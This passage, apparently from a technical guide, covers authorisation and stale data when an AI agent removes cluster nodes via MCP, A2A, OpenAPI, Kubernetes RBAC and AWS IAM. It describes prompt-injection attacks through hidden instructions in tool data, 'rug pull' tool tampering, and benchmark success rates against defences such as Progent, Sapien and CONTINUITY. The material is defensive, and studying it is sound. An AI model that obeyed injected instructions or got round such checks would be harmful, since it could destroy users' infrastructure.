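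Having the handle must not be enough to authorise a call. The handle appears in the conversation, which the host may log, and the model may pass it to another server's tool by mistake. If `insp_7f3a` alone were enough to remove node-17, anyone who read the log could remove it. The caller's permissions may also have changed since the inspection. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore recommends checking the caller's authorisation against the handle on every call.

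A server without authentication has no caller identity to check, so anyone who holds the handle can use it. In that case, the guidance recommends long random handles with a limited lifetime. It warns against handles with a visible structure, because a caller who sees `inspection-17` can guess `inspection-18`. The tool's description should include the handle's lifetime, and using an expired handle should produce a specific expiry error. In the clean-up, that error would prompt the agent to inspect the node again.

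Even if the server checks the handle perfectly, it cannot determine whether the engineer wanted the removal or an instruction hidden in a job name prompted it, because it receives the same two calls either way.

### The system behind the server

The scheduler holds the authoritative record of which jobs are running. If it checks for jobs and removes the node as a single operation, no job can start in between. If the MCP server queries the scheduler and then sends the removal, a job can still start in between, although the gap shrinks from 75 seconds to perhaps a fraction of a second.

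If the MCP server connects through one shared service account, the scheduler can protect a running job from every caller, but it cannot enforce a rule that only the database team may remove its own spare. The MCP server must either enforce that rule itself or pass the caller's identity to the scheduler in a trustworthy form.

### Tools that change after approval

The checks so far assume that a tool still does what it did when the team approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a "rug pull", in which a provider alters an approved tool without triggering a new request for consent. In the paper's example, a user approves a tool that downloads wallpaper. Weeks later, the provider keeps the tool's name and version number but changes the code on its server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads the matches.

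An MCP server can notify the client that its list of tools has changed, and the client can then fetch the list again. But the notification does not include details of the change, and a malicious server can avoid sending the notification at all.

In the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the tool provider signs a definition that contains the tool's description, schema, version and required permissions. The client verifies the signature and, when the user approves the tool, stores the version and a hash of the definition. If either changes, the client asks the user again. In the OAuth variant, an identity provider issues a token that names the tool and its version, so clients can rely on a few identity providers instead of managing a key for every tool provider.

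This works well against an impostor that copies a trusted tool's name and description, because the impostor cannot produce the signature. It works less well against the wallpaper tool. Its provider changed only the code, so the definition, hash and signature would all remain valid. Bhatt and colleagues propose including a hash of the backend's API contract, a formal description of the interface behind the tool. That would expose a changed interface, but the provider could still upload documents without changing the interface.

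ETDI's second layer checks each call before the tool runs. The host or server sends a policy engine the tool's identity, the action, the target and context such as the user and the time, and the engine returns permit or deny. Its rules could protect the database team's spare and restrict which tools may call which others. Bhatt and colleagues published a demonstration implementation, written for the March 2025 revision of MCP, but no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much time it adds. They expect each policy query to slow the call and acknowledge that writing and debugging the policies takes expertise. Someone would also have to audit servers and clients to make sure they do not bypass the engine.

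### Rules over tool names and arguments

*Progent*, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, checks each call between the agent and its tools. A policy for the clean-up could contain these rules, in a shortened form of its notation:

```
forbid remove_node     when { node == "node-04" }
allow  remove_node     when { node match "^node-[0-9]+$" }
allow  get_node_status when { true }
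```

Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A blocked call normally returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. The check does not use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

A language model does write the policy, from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, the model first judges whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the result of the call. If so, it proposes a new policy with the result in view. This second step is open to attack, because the result may contain planted instructions. Progent therefore compares the two policies before it applies the new one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

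*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that *P*′ allows no call that *P* did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical constraints can hold together, makes the comparison. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or from a preset rule. If the agent finds that only node-17 is idle, narrowing `remove_node` to that node happens automatically. Adding a tool that deletes backups does not.

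On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to simulate a careless user, so the approval step contributed little to the results. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and human review of the initial policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so review may not take much time, although none of these tasks involved managing a cluster.

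Progent's rules cover one call at a time. To make a removal depend on an earlier reading, Progent has to have a model rewrite the policy after the reading arrives. *Sapien*, a later system from Google by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, writes the dependency into the policy from the start. A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of calls and can store their results for later checks. For the clean-up it might read:

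```python
(get_node_status@readings)* . remove_node(node=PREDICATE(was_idle))*

def was_idle(node):
    return any(r.args["node"] == node and r.result["running_jobs"] == 0
               for r in readings)
```

The first line permits any number of status readings followed by any number of removals. The function restricts removals to nodes that a stored reading showed as idle, so Sapien would reject the removal of a node the agent had never inspected. MCP itself does not link removals to readings in this way.

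The function would still have allowed the removal of node-17 at 14:01:15, because the stored reading showed no jobs. If the status tool returned the time of observation, the function could also reject old readings. A subtler fault is that if the agent reads a node twice and finds it idle and then busy, `any` returns true because of the first reading, and the removal goes ahead. The rule should have used the latest reading.

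Sapien can also leave part of a policy unspecified until the agent has fetched data such as a list of tasks the user told it to carry out. It can ask a language model yes-or-no questions that code cannot settle, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

Tiffany and colleagues evaluated Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent, then checking whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and over 600 tools, the attacks misused tools that the task needed. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these attacks in the full test, while the list ruled out 32.4%. These figures are not comparable with Progent's, which measure how often planted instructions succeeded against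 an agent that might have resisted them on its own.

Across the full Toolathlon suite, agents under Sapien came within 4% of the success rate of agents with no policy, but an average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. Writing the policy took 148 seconds on average, while a deterministic check took less than a millisecond. For the clean-up, when Sapien adds time matters more than how much it adds. Writing a policy before the first reading does not make any reading older. But filling in an open part of a policy took between 74 and 196 seconds, which could double the age of the data or more if it happened between a status reading and a removal.

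Argument rules also work better with narrow tools. Tiffany and colleagues note that a narrow tool's effect is explicit in its arguments, whereas checking arbitrary code against the user's intent would require analysing the program. In their Toolathlon tests, they disabled the arbitrary Python tool for all agents and made Sapien's policies restrict which terminal commands could run.

### Carrying a decision from one control to the next

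Even if the gateway decides correctly, the wrong machine can be deleted if a later component changes the request. Suppose the gateway approves the removal of node-17, and an adapter then translates that name into the cloud provider's identifier for the machine. Because of a fault or an attack, the adapter produces the identifier of the database team's spare instead. It signs the request, and the provider verifies the signature and deletes the spare. The signature shows who sent the request, but not that the identifier refers to the node the gateway approved.

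*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) calls this a security-context discontinuity and proposes contracts between components. Each contract states what a component may assume about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which fields it must preserve and which it may transform. When the adapter replaces `node-17` with a machine identifier, it must supply a statement that contains both values and is signed by a separate trusted directory. A verifier checks the whole chain back to the original grant and issues a single-use permit for that exact action. Immediately before the action runs, the last component checks that the permit matches the caller and the action, has not expired, and is still valid under current policy.

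That last check would stop the removal if the team had revoked the agent's permission a second earlier. It would not detect the new job on node-17, because CONTINUITY rechecks the authorisation, not the state of the cluster. To detect the job, the last component would need its own rule that queries the scheduler.

Zheng and Yang, founders of the security company ZAST.AI, tested CONTINUITY on 3,460 synthetic scenarios. Of these, 2,560 were attacks based on 32 kinds of fault, and none caused a harmful effect. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 legitimate tasks. A simpler combination, with a gateway policy and a permit tied to the final action but no check on the steps between them, let 65.6% of the attacks through. The tests involved no language model, and the same people designed the defence and the faults. The results are good evidence that the code implements the design, but Zheng and Yang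 warn against using them to estimate real-world risk. The full process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding networks, external policy services and durable storage. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it, but an organisation would have to route every path to the cluster through these checks, including direct shell access, and write a contract for each component.

### Who writes and maintains the rules?

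All of these designs depend on correct rules. Progent and Sapien reduce the labour by having a model write them, but the model works from the user's request and the tool descriptions, without seeing the environment in advance. One Sapien policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request when the database contained "London Luxury", so it blocked a legitimate action. Other policies were too loose, such as allowing changes throughout a directory when the task needed only one file. If a request is vague, such as "tidy up the cluster", the generated policy may also permit far more than the user intended.

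Agents do not always recover when an overly strict rule blocks a call. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84% of Sapien's blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls were followed by an allowed one, mostly because the blocked calls made changes that the agent had no other way to make. The agent also has no other way to do what `remove_node` does. But a mistaken block would only leave an idle node running until morning, which costs money but destroys nothing, so strict rules are acceptable for the clean-up.

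The clean-up agent may not need a model to write its policies. Tiffany and colleagues argue that fixed policies suit agents with a single purpose, and that generated policies are for general assistants whose tasks vary with each request. The clean-up has the same purpose every night, so the operations team could write a few rules by hand and test them against the records of earlier nights before letting the agent remove anything. The team would still have to maintain the rules. For example, the rule above that forbids the removal of `node-04` protects the database team's spare only until that team moves its reservation to another machine. A rule that looks up the reservation when the call arrives would not need editing, provided that the database team keeps its reservations up to date.

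## What does the Model Context Protocol say about how old data is?

A team that lets its agent remove only idle nodes needs to know how recently each node was found to be idle. Since its revision of 28 July 2026, MCP has required servers to attach a time to live (TTL) to some results, but not to the results of tool calls. The reading of zero jobs on node-17 came from a tool call, so under the current rules it could still reach the agent with no indication of its age.

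### The two caching fields

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* lists six operations whose completed results must include two fields, `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`:

| Operation | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `server/discover` | The protocol versions and features that the server supports |
| `tools/list` | The available tools |
| `prompts/list` | The available prompt templates |
| `resources/list` | The available resources |
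| `resources/templates/list` | Address patterns for resources, such as one with a blank for a node's name |
| `resources/read` | The contents of a resource |

The first five describe what the server offers, and only `resources/read` returns the data itself. A resource is a piece of readable data with its own address. In Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the host application decides how to use resources, whereas the model normally chooses which tools to call. An agent that uses only tool calls could finish a clean-up without receiving any reading with a TTL.

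Suppose that the cluster server also offers the status of each node as a resource. The result of reading node-17's status might be:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "contents": [
    {
      "uri": "cluster://nodes/node-17/status",
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"node\": \"node-17\", \"running_jobs\": 0}"
    }
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

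`cacheScope` controls who may reuse the result. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat it as fresh, here five minutes. The client records the local time at which the response arrived, *t_received*, and the result is fresh while

now < *t_received* + `ttlMs`.

Once the TTL runs out, the result is stale, and the client should fetch it again the next time it needs the data. A TTL of zero makes the result stale immediately. Clients should treat a negative or missing TTL as zero, though only older servers should omit it. The specification advises against fetching automatically every time a TTL runs out. Clients that do so must randomise their timing and slow down when necessary, so that they do not all contact the server at once.

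The specification calls the TTL "a freshness hint, not a guarantee". The server may change the data before the TTL expires, and the client may fetch it again early. `ttlMs` is the server's estimate of how long the client can reasonably wait before asking again. The client cannot tell from it how old the data already was when it arrived.

The time to live (TTL) that a server sends may not reflect a developer's estimate of how long the data stays fresh. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a server built with the official Python development kit sends a TTL of zero and a private scope by default. This default is safe, but a client that receives zero can't determine whether the data changes every second or the developer left the setting alone.

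### Why MCP added a time to live

The fields come from SEP-2549, a proposal to change the specification that McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, opened in April. Until then, clients learned of changes through notifications from the server. McCaffrey gives four reasons for adding a TTL:

- Many clients and servers have trouble keeping open the long-lived HTTP streams that notifications need.
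- Simple servers whose lists rarely or never change still had to implement notifications if they wanted clients to stay current.
- A client could not distinguish a tool list that changes once a day from one that changes every second.
- Web caches and the internet's domain name system already used time limits successfully.

She put the fields in the message body because MCP also runs over standard input and output, where there are no HTTP headers. The unit is milliseconds because MCP's system for long-running tasks needs limits shorter than a second, and she wanted one unit throughout the protocol.

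These reasons are mostly about how often a client should fetch a list again, whereas the agent on node-17 needed to know when the monitoring system had counted the jobs. McCaffrey considers an excessively long TTL a minimal security risk because clients can ignore it or fetch again if they suspect a change, for example after a tool call returns an unexpected error about invalid parameters. This works for an outdated list of tools, since calling a tool that no longer exists produces an error. It doesn't work for an outdated count of running jobs, because the removal succeeds without an error and the first sign of a problem is the dead job.

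The Python kit reduces any TTL above 24 hours to 24 hours. That limit is sensible for a list of tools but far too long for the status of a node.

### What a tool result can include instead

The Model Context Protocol schema defines three main fields for a tool result: `content`, `structuredContent` and `isError`. A server may add other fields, such as `ttlMs`, but the protocol doesn't define what `ttlMs` means in a tool result, and clients need not act on it.

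A good reason not to cache tool results in general is that a client that answered a second `remove_node` call with the saved result of the first would report a removal that had never happened. This reason does not apply to stating a result's age, because a reading could include the time of observation even if every call went to the server.

The Python kit's cache does not cover tool calls, so a new `get_node_status` call always reaches the server. But the old result stays in the conversation, and the model may rely on it an hour later. The same can happen with a resource that the host has copied into the conversation. When the resource's TTL expires, the client's saved copy becomes stale, but the text in the conversation stays the same unless the host removes or labels it.

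#### The `lastModified` annotation

MCP has one standard field for a time connected with the data itself. `lastModified` is an optional annotation that records when a resource was last modified, for example `2026-10-07T14:00:00Z`. Servers can attach it to resources and to the blocks of text or other content in a tool result. The cluster server could send its reading this way:

```json
{
  "type": "text",
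  "text": "{\"node\": \"node-17\", \"running_jobs\": 0}",
  "annotations": { "lastModified": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z" }
}
```

The time when data last changed may differ from the time when it was last checked. Suppose node-17 became idle when it finished its last job at 09:00, and the monitoring system confirmed at 14:00 that it was still idle. A developer could defend sending either time, since the schema's examples include both the last activity in an open file and the time at which someone attached a resource. If the server sends 09:00, a cautious agent may reject a good reading as too old. If it sends 14:00, a client that expects the time of the last change will misinterpret it.

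The data may also arrive without the annotation. In the schema, the contents that `resources/read` returns have no annotations field. A client can find `lastModified` in the resource's entry in `resources/list`, but if it fetched that list earlier, the time may belong to an older version of the contents. For a resource embedded in a tool result, the schema defines annotations beside the resource, but its example places them inside it, so a client that checks only one place could miss the time. The specification suggests displaying the time or sorting by it, but sets no rule for rejecting old data.

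#### Fields and links that the developer adds

A developer can avoid this ambiguity by adding a field such as `observed_at` to the tool's output. MCP lets a tool declare an output schema, and the server must then return structured results that conform to it. If the schema requires `observed_at`, a result without it violates the protocol, and a client that validates the result can detect the omission. However, MCP does not prompt developers to add such a field. The Model Context Protocol specification for tools includes an example tool that retrieves current weather data, and its output schema requires temperature, conditions and humidity, but no time.

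The tool could also return a link to the resource `cluster://nodes/node-17/status`. The client can then read the resource and receive a TTL, or ask the server to notify it of changes. MCP's freshness rules apply to the data only if the host follows the link, which takes another request. Embedding the resource's contents in the tool result avoids that request, but MCP doesn't require a TTL in that case because the whole message is still a tool result.

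### How a fresh reading can be eight minutes old

Even where a TTL is compulsory, it may understate the age of the data. Suppose that the monitoring system samples each node every 60 seconds. The cluster server keeps its copy of a sample for 120 seconds before it asks the monitoring system again, and declares a TTL of 300 seconds to clients. In the worst case, events run as follows:

| Time | Event | Age of the reading |
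|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The monitoring system samples node-17 | 0 seconds |
| 14:01:00 | The cluster server copies the sample just before a new one replaces it | 60 seconds |
| 14:03:00 | The client reads the resource just before the server's copy expires | 180 seconds |
| 14:08:00 | The client's TTL expires | 480 seconds |

The client follows the formula correctly throughout. It receives the reading at 14:03:00, adds 300 seconds, and treats it as fresh until 14:08:00. By then the reading is eight minutes old. If *S* is the sampling interval, *C* the time for which the server keeps its copy and *T* the declared TTL, the greatest possible age, leaving aside network delays, is

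*S* + *C* + *T* = 60 + 120 + 300 = 480 seconds.

Most readings would be younger than the worst case. If each delay is equally likely to take any value up to its maximum, the average age at the time of use is 240 seconds. But the client cannot distinguish a good case from the worst one, because it receives the same `ttlMs` in both.

Setting the TTL to zero does not guarantee live data, because it removes only the last of the three delays. The client then contacts the server every time it needs the status, but the server may still return a sample that is 180 seconds old.

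The server can do better if the monitoring system supplies the time of each sample. Suppose the team wants clients to stop using a reading 300 seconds after the sample. If the reading is already *a* milliseconds old when the server sends it, the server can declare

`ttlMs` = max(0, 300000 − *a*).

At 14:03:00 the reading is 180 seconds old, so the server would set `ttlMs` to 120,000 (120 seconds), and the client would stop treating the reading as fresh at 14:05:00. MCP allows servers to do this because each response has its own `ttlMs`, but it does not require them to.

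#### The comparison with HTTP

The specification describes `ttlMs` as analogous to `max-age`, the HTTP setting for how long a response stays fresh. MCP does not copy HTTP's `Age` header, which, according to http.dev, gives the time since the original server generated the response. In HTTP, the recipient compares this age with `max-age`, so time the response has already spent in a cache counts against its limit.

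Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *HTTP Caching*, set out the current standard, and hnakamur (2024), in *多段HTTPプロキシでのAgeヘッダ*, quotes its two ways of calculating age:

```
apparent_age        = max(0, response_time - date_value)
corrected_age_value = age_value + (response_time - request_time)
```

HTTP has two ways to estimate a response's age. The first subtracts the date on the response from the time it arrived, which works only if the two machines' clocks agree. The second adds the time between sending the request and receiving the response to the value of the `Age` header, so the clocks don't have to agree. MCP's formula also avoids comparing clocks, but it starts counting at receipt and so leaves out earlier delays. A field like `Age` would have let MCP include those delays, still without comparing clocks.

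Suppose the cluster server in the example were an HTTP cache and the monitoring system had set a `max-age` of 300 seconds. The response would reach the client at 14:03:00 with an `Age` of 120, so the client would treat the reading as fresh for another 180 seconds, until 14:06:00. The reading would then be 360 seconds old. This is better than 480 but still above 300, because HTTP counts from when the monitoring system answered the request, and the sample was already 60 seconds old by then. The client could account for those 60 seconds only if it knew the time of observation.

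Shared gateways can make the difference larger. MCP lets a gateway store a public result and serve it to other clients, but the caching rules contain no instruction to reduce `ttlMs` by the time the gateway has held the result. If a gateway received the reading at 14:03:00 and passed it on just before 14:08:00 with the TTL unchanged, the next client could treat it as fresh until 14:13:00, when the reading would be 780 seconds old.

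### Change notifications

A server can also notify clients when data changes. The client opens a stream with `subscriptions/listen` and names the resources that it wants to watch. It can also ask to hear about changes to the lists of tools, prompts or resources. The server first acknowledges the types of notification that it will send, leaving out any that it does not support, so the client should compare the acknowledgement with its request. When the status of node-17 changes, the server sends:

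```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/resources/updated",
  "params": {
    "_meta": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/subscriptionId": 7 },
    "uri": "cluster://nodes/node-17/status"
  }
}
```

The notification makes the client's saved copy stale immediately, even if its TTL has not expired. It does not include the new status or the time of the change, so the client has to read the resource again. The host must also add the new reading to the conversation before the model can use it.

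A server can't send a notification about a change until it detects the change. The job on node-17 started at 14:01:10, and the agent removed the node at 14:01:15. The monitoring system takes samples every 60 seconds and would first have recorded the job at 14:02:00, so even a perfectly reliable notification based on those samples would have come at least 45 seconds too late. A notification could have helped only if the scheduler had reported the new job directly to the cluster server, and even then the client would have had five seconds to act on it.

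The client's software can also cause it to use old data. In the Python kit, a notification removes only the saved result with the exact address it names. If the client has saved a summary of all the nodes at `cluster://nodes`, a notification about `cluster://nodes/node-17/status` does not remove that summary. A request made at the same time as a notification may also receive the old copy once more, because the kit handles the two separately.

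#### What the client misses when the stream breaks

Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) recommends that a server send a final response before deliberately closing a subscription. If the connection drops without that response, the client may treat the drop as a reason to reconnect. Over standard input and output, it must then subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of the earlier subscription.

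A client that reconnects does not receive the notifications it missed. The July revision removed HTTP clients' ability to resume a broken stream and have messages resent, according to the Model Context Protocol list of changes. Suppose a client reads that node-17 is idle at 14:03:00, loses its connection at 14:04:00 and reconnects at 14:05:00. If a job started while it was disconnected, the client will not receive the notification and may treat the old reading as fresh until 14:08:00.

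A careful client would therefore discard its saved copies whenever a stream breaks, subscribe again, wait for the acknowledgement and then read every watched resource. If it read the resources before subscribing, it could miss a change made in between. The specification does not require these steps.

When no notifications arrive, the client also can't easily tell whether nothing has changed or the connection has failed, until it detects the failure. In either case, the TTL limits how long the client treats cached data as fresh, which is a good reason to keep the TTL short even when the server sends notifications.

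### Stale data during errors

If a client fails to fetch new data, the specification allows it to use its stale copy. The specification sets no maximum age for that copy and does not require the client to tell the model that the data is stale. Using a stale list of tools is usually harmless, because the agent can keep working through a brief network fault and the server will reject a call to a tool that no longer exists.

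The same permission is dangerous for the status of a node. A fault in the cluster may prevent the client from fetching a new reading and also cause the scheduler to move jobs to other machines. The client would then rely on old data while the cluster was changing quickly. The Python kit does not use this permission and returns the error when a new request fails, so an agent with a rule to remove only idle nodes can leave the node alone.

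### Lists that span several pages

A server can divide a long list into pages, each with its own TTL, which starts when the client receives the page. MCP does not guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. Suppose the cluster server lists its nodes as resources, 100 to a page. The client fetches the first page, and then someone removes a node that was on it. If the server identifies pages by position, the node that was in position 101 moves to position 100 and appears on neither the saved first page nor the second page when the client fetches it. An agent that checks the list for reserved machines could miss that node.

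The specification recommends that a client that needs a consistent snapshot start again from the first page. This shortens the time the client takes to assemble the list, but the list can still change between pages. The Python kit saves only the first page and always fetches the later ones, so a client can combine a first page several minutes old with a current second page. For a clean-up, the developer can tell the kit to ignore its saved copy and fetch the first page again. A server that needs to provide a true snapshot would have to build one itself, for example by returning the whole list in a single result.

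### Public and private results

The `cacheScope` field is either `private` or `public`. A client or gateway may reuse a private result only within the same authorisation context, so a different access token requires a different cache. Anyone may store a public result and serve it to any user. McCaffrey made the field compulsory because older servers had no safe default.

Wrongly marking a result public can disclose data. Suppose the status of each node includes the names of its jobs, and the cluster server shows each engineer only her own team's jobs. If the developer marks this status public, a gateway may save one engineer's answer and give it to an engineer on another team. The cluster server checked the first engineer's token correctly, but it never receives the second request, so it cannot refuse it. The specification states that a public answer can be shared in this way even when the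 original request required authentication.

Marking a filtered list of tools as public is less serious. An intern might receive an administrator's list, which includes `remove_node`, but the server can still refuse the call. An administrator's agent might also receive the intern's list, which would not show that it can remove nodes. Servers must not rely on `cacheScope` to control access, and the Python kit's documentation calls it "a label, not a lock". As a precaution, the kit shares public results between users only if the developer turns sharing on.

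Private results can also outlast a change in permissions. When a client answers from its own cache, the server cannot check whether the caller may still see the data. An engineer who loses access to the cluster at 14:04:00 could therefore still see a reading that her client saved at 14:03:00. Conversely, an agent that gains `nodes:remove` through step-up authorisation may have already saved a list of tools without `remove_node`. The specification's rule about different tokens should prevent the client from reusing that list. In the Python kit, however, the cache does not respond when authorisation changes during a session, so the developer has to refresh the list or create a new client.

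## What do other agent interfaces and the infrastructure's own access systems provide?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) cannot make a permission depend on whether node-17 is idle, and it does not require tool results to include their age. A team could instead connect its agent to the cluster through function calling, an OpenAPI description or the Agent2Agent protocol. All three have the same two gaps, although each handles some part of the problem better than MCP does. Whichever the team chooses, the request ends up at Kubernetes or a cloud provider, which applies its own access rules.

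### Function calling

Function calling is the feature of a model provider's API that lets a model request a tool. The application follows the same loop as an MCP host, but defines and runs the functions itself, without a separate server. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use different field names for the same exchange. MCP normally relies on function calling, because a host has to present its servers' tools to the model in this form.

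The API key in these requests identifies the application to the model provider, not to the cluster. The application's own code decides whether to run `remove_node` and with which credentials. This suits a small team, because the application already has the user's login session and can refuse a call in a few lines of code. But each application that offers the function needs its own copy of this check, and an application without it will remove nodes for any user.

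Function calling has no standard field for the time of an observation either. A developer can add `observed_at` to the output and be sure it reaches the model, because the same application runs the function and forwards the result. The developer of an MCP server cannot be sure of this, because someone else usually writes the client.

### OpenAPI

OpenAPI is a standard format for describing an HTTP API, including its addresses, arguments and responses. An agent framework can turn each operation in the description into a function for the model. The description can also state which credentials each operation needs. In shortened form, the cluster's might read:

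```yaml
components:
  securitySchemes:
    clusterLogin:
      type: oauth2
      flows:
        clientCredentials:
          tokenUrl: https://auth.example.com/token
          scopes:
            nodes:read: Read the status of nodes
            nodes:remove: Remove nodes
paths:
  /nodes/{name}:
    get:
      security:
        - clusterLogin: [nodes:read]
    delete:
      security:
        - clusterLogin: [nodes:remove]
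```

A client can read in an OpenAPI file, before its first call, that removing a node requires the `nodes:remove` scope. A reviewer can also compare the permissions for every operation in one place. An MCP server can publish the scopes it supports, but the protocol has no field that assigns a scope to a tool, so the client typically finds out which scope a tool needs when the server refuses a call. Besides OAuth, OpenAPI can describe API keys, HTTP authentication, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

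The description lists permissions but does not enforce them. If the API's developer forgets to check the token, anyone will be able to remove a node, even though the description still lists `nodes:remove`.

An API described this way can use HTTP headers such as `Age` to indicate freshness, and the description can document them. However, a framework that passes only the response body to the model will drop the headers. A required `observed_at` field in the body avoids this problem, as it does in an MCP output schema.

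### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent give work to another. Version 1.0.0 appeared in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May. Suppose an engineer's general assistant hands the clean-up to a specialist agent run by the operations team. The assistant first fetches the specialist's agent card, a document that lists its skills, addresses and security requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* bases its security schemes on OpenAPI's and lets a card set requirements for the whole agent or for a single skill. The card could therefore require `nodes:read` for reporting idle nodes and `nodes:remove` for removing them.

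These requirements are hard to apply because a request does not name a skill. The assistant sends a message such as "remove the idle nodes", and the specialist works out what that involves. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that a policy engine between the two agents has no operation name to check. A gateway in front of an MCP server can at least read the tool name, such as `remove_node`.

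AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow the caller's permissions, since otherwise a caller could gain authority by claiming it. The specialist would still have to check the work it actually performs. The extension is only an illustration, and nobody has registered it.

A2A has better support for pausing for approval. If the specialist lacks the authority to remove node-17, it can set its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The assistant can then do the same with its own task, so the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person. With suitable software, that person can review the original goal and the specific removal together.

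The current draft of the specification lets implementers decide what an approval means, including what it covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The pause does not itself authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential it obtains this way also covers later messages on the same task. An implementer who wants approval to lapse when node-17 receives a job must define and enforce that rule.

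A2A handles the freshness of tasks better than the freshness of data. A client that subscribes to a task must receive its current state as the first event, whereas an MCP client has to subscribe and then read the resource separately. A task's status can also include a timestamp, but the data behind the status may be older. For example, a status stamped 14:00:40 might record when the specialist reported node-17 idle, based on a monitoring sample that was already 40 seconds old. Agents can attach source metadata through extensions, such as the specification's example of a citation extension that records each source and its date of access, but the core protocol does not require this metadata.

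| Interface | Authorisation | Freshness |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | The application's code decides | No standard field |
| OpenAPI | Declares credentials and scopes for each operation; the API enforces them | HTTP headers, or fields that the developer adds |
| A2A | Declares requirements for each agent and skill; requires access checks on tasks; can pause for approval | Times and updates for tasks; source metadata only through extensions |
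| MCP | Optional OAuth flow with scopes; no field that assigns a scope to a tool | Time to live for lists and resources, but not for tool results |

### A Kubernetes role that can read nodes

Kubernetes checks requests to its API through role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions to users, groups and service accounts (identities for software). The operations team could give its clean-up agent a service account and this rule:

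```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: node-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRoleBinding
metadata:
  name: cleanup-agent-reads-nodes
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: cleanup-agent
  namespace: operations
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
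  kind: ClusterRole
  name: node-reader
```

The first part defines the permission, and the second grants it to the agent. Both have to apply to the whole cluster because nodes do not belong to any namespace (a subdivision of a cluster). The rule omits `delete`, so Kubernetes refuses any request from this account to delete a node, whether it comes from a narrow tool, a shell command or a script that the model wrote.

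The refusal depends on every other permission the account holds. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that permissions only add up and that RBAC has no deny rules. Every service account also belongs to groups, so a binding that lets all service accounts in the `operations` namespace delete nodes would let the clean-up agent delete them too. An agent with the built-in `edit` role could also gain permissions indirectly, because that role lets it run programs as any service account in a namespace, including a more powerful one.

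RBAC is a poor fit once the team wants to allow some removals. A rule can permit `delete` for a list of named nodes, but it cannot depend on whether a node is idle, how many nodes have already been removed that night or whether a node belongs to the batch pool. RBAC has no deny rules, so protecting the database team's spare means listing every other node by name and updating the list as machines come and go. A script could write the names of the idle nodes into the rule each evening, but in Kubernetes an empty list of names permits deletion of every node, so on a night with no idle nodes the script could authorise the agent to remove the entire cluster.

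### Cloud identity policies

A node in a cloud cluster is usually a rented virtual machine, and anyone with suitable cloud credentials can shut it down without sending a request to Kubernetes. The read-only role therefore protects node-17 only if the agent's cloud credentials are limited as well. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, controls access through policies in its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system:

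```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "ec2:DescribeInstances", "Resource": "*" },
    { "Effect": "Deny", "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances", "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

IAM refuses any action that no policy allows, so the first statement alone would make the agent read-only. The second guards against someone later attaching a broader policy, because an explicit denial overrides any permission. But it blocks only the action it names. An agent allowed to manage the service that automatically adds and removes machines could have that service terminate the machine instead. A short list of allowed actions therefore protects better than a long list of denials.

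In its guidance on secure access patterns for agents, AWS recommends combining several layers of policy. Let *R* be the actions that a role's own policies allow. A session policy *S* applies to one set of temporary credentials, and a permission boundary *B* is a ceiling that a security team attaches to the role. Leaving other kinds of policy aside, the agent may perform only the actions in

*R* ∩ *S* ∩ *B*.

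If the role allows both reading and terminating machines but the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. The team's software could use such credentials for status checks and get broader ones only when it needs to remove a machine. This works when the team controls the agent's code. An agent with a shell tool that can access the underlying role could request new credentials without the session policy, so the role itself still needs tight limits.

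#### Separate rules for calls made through MCP

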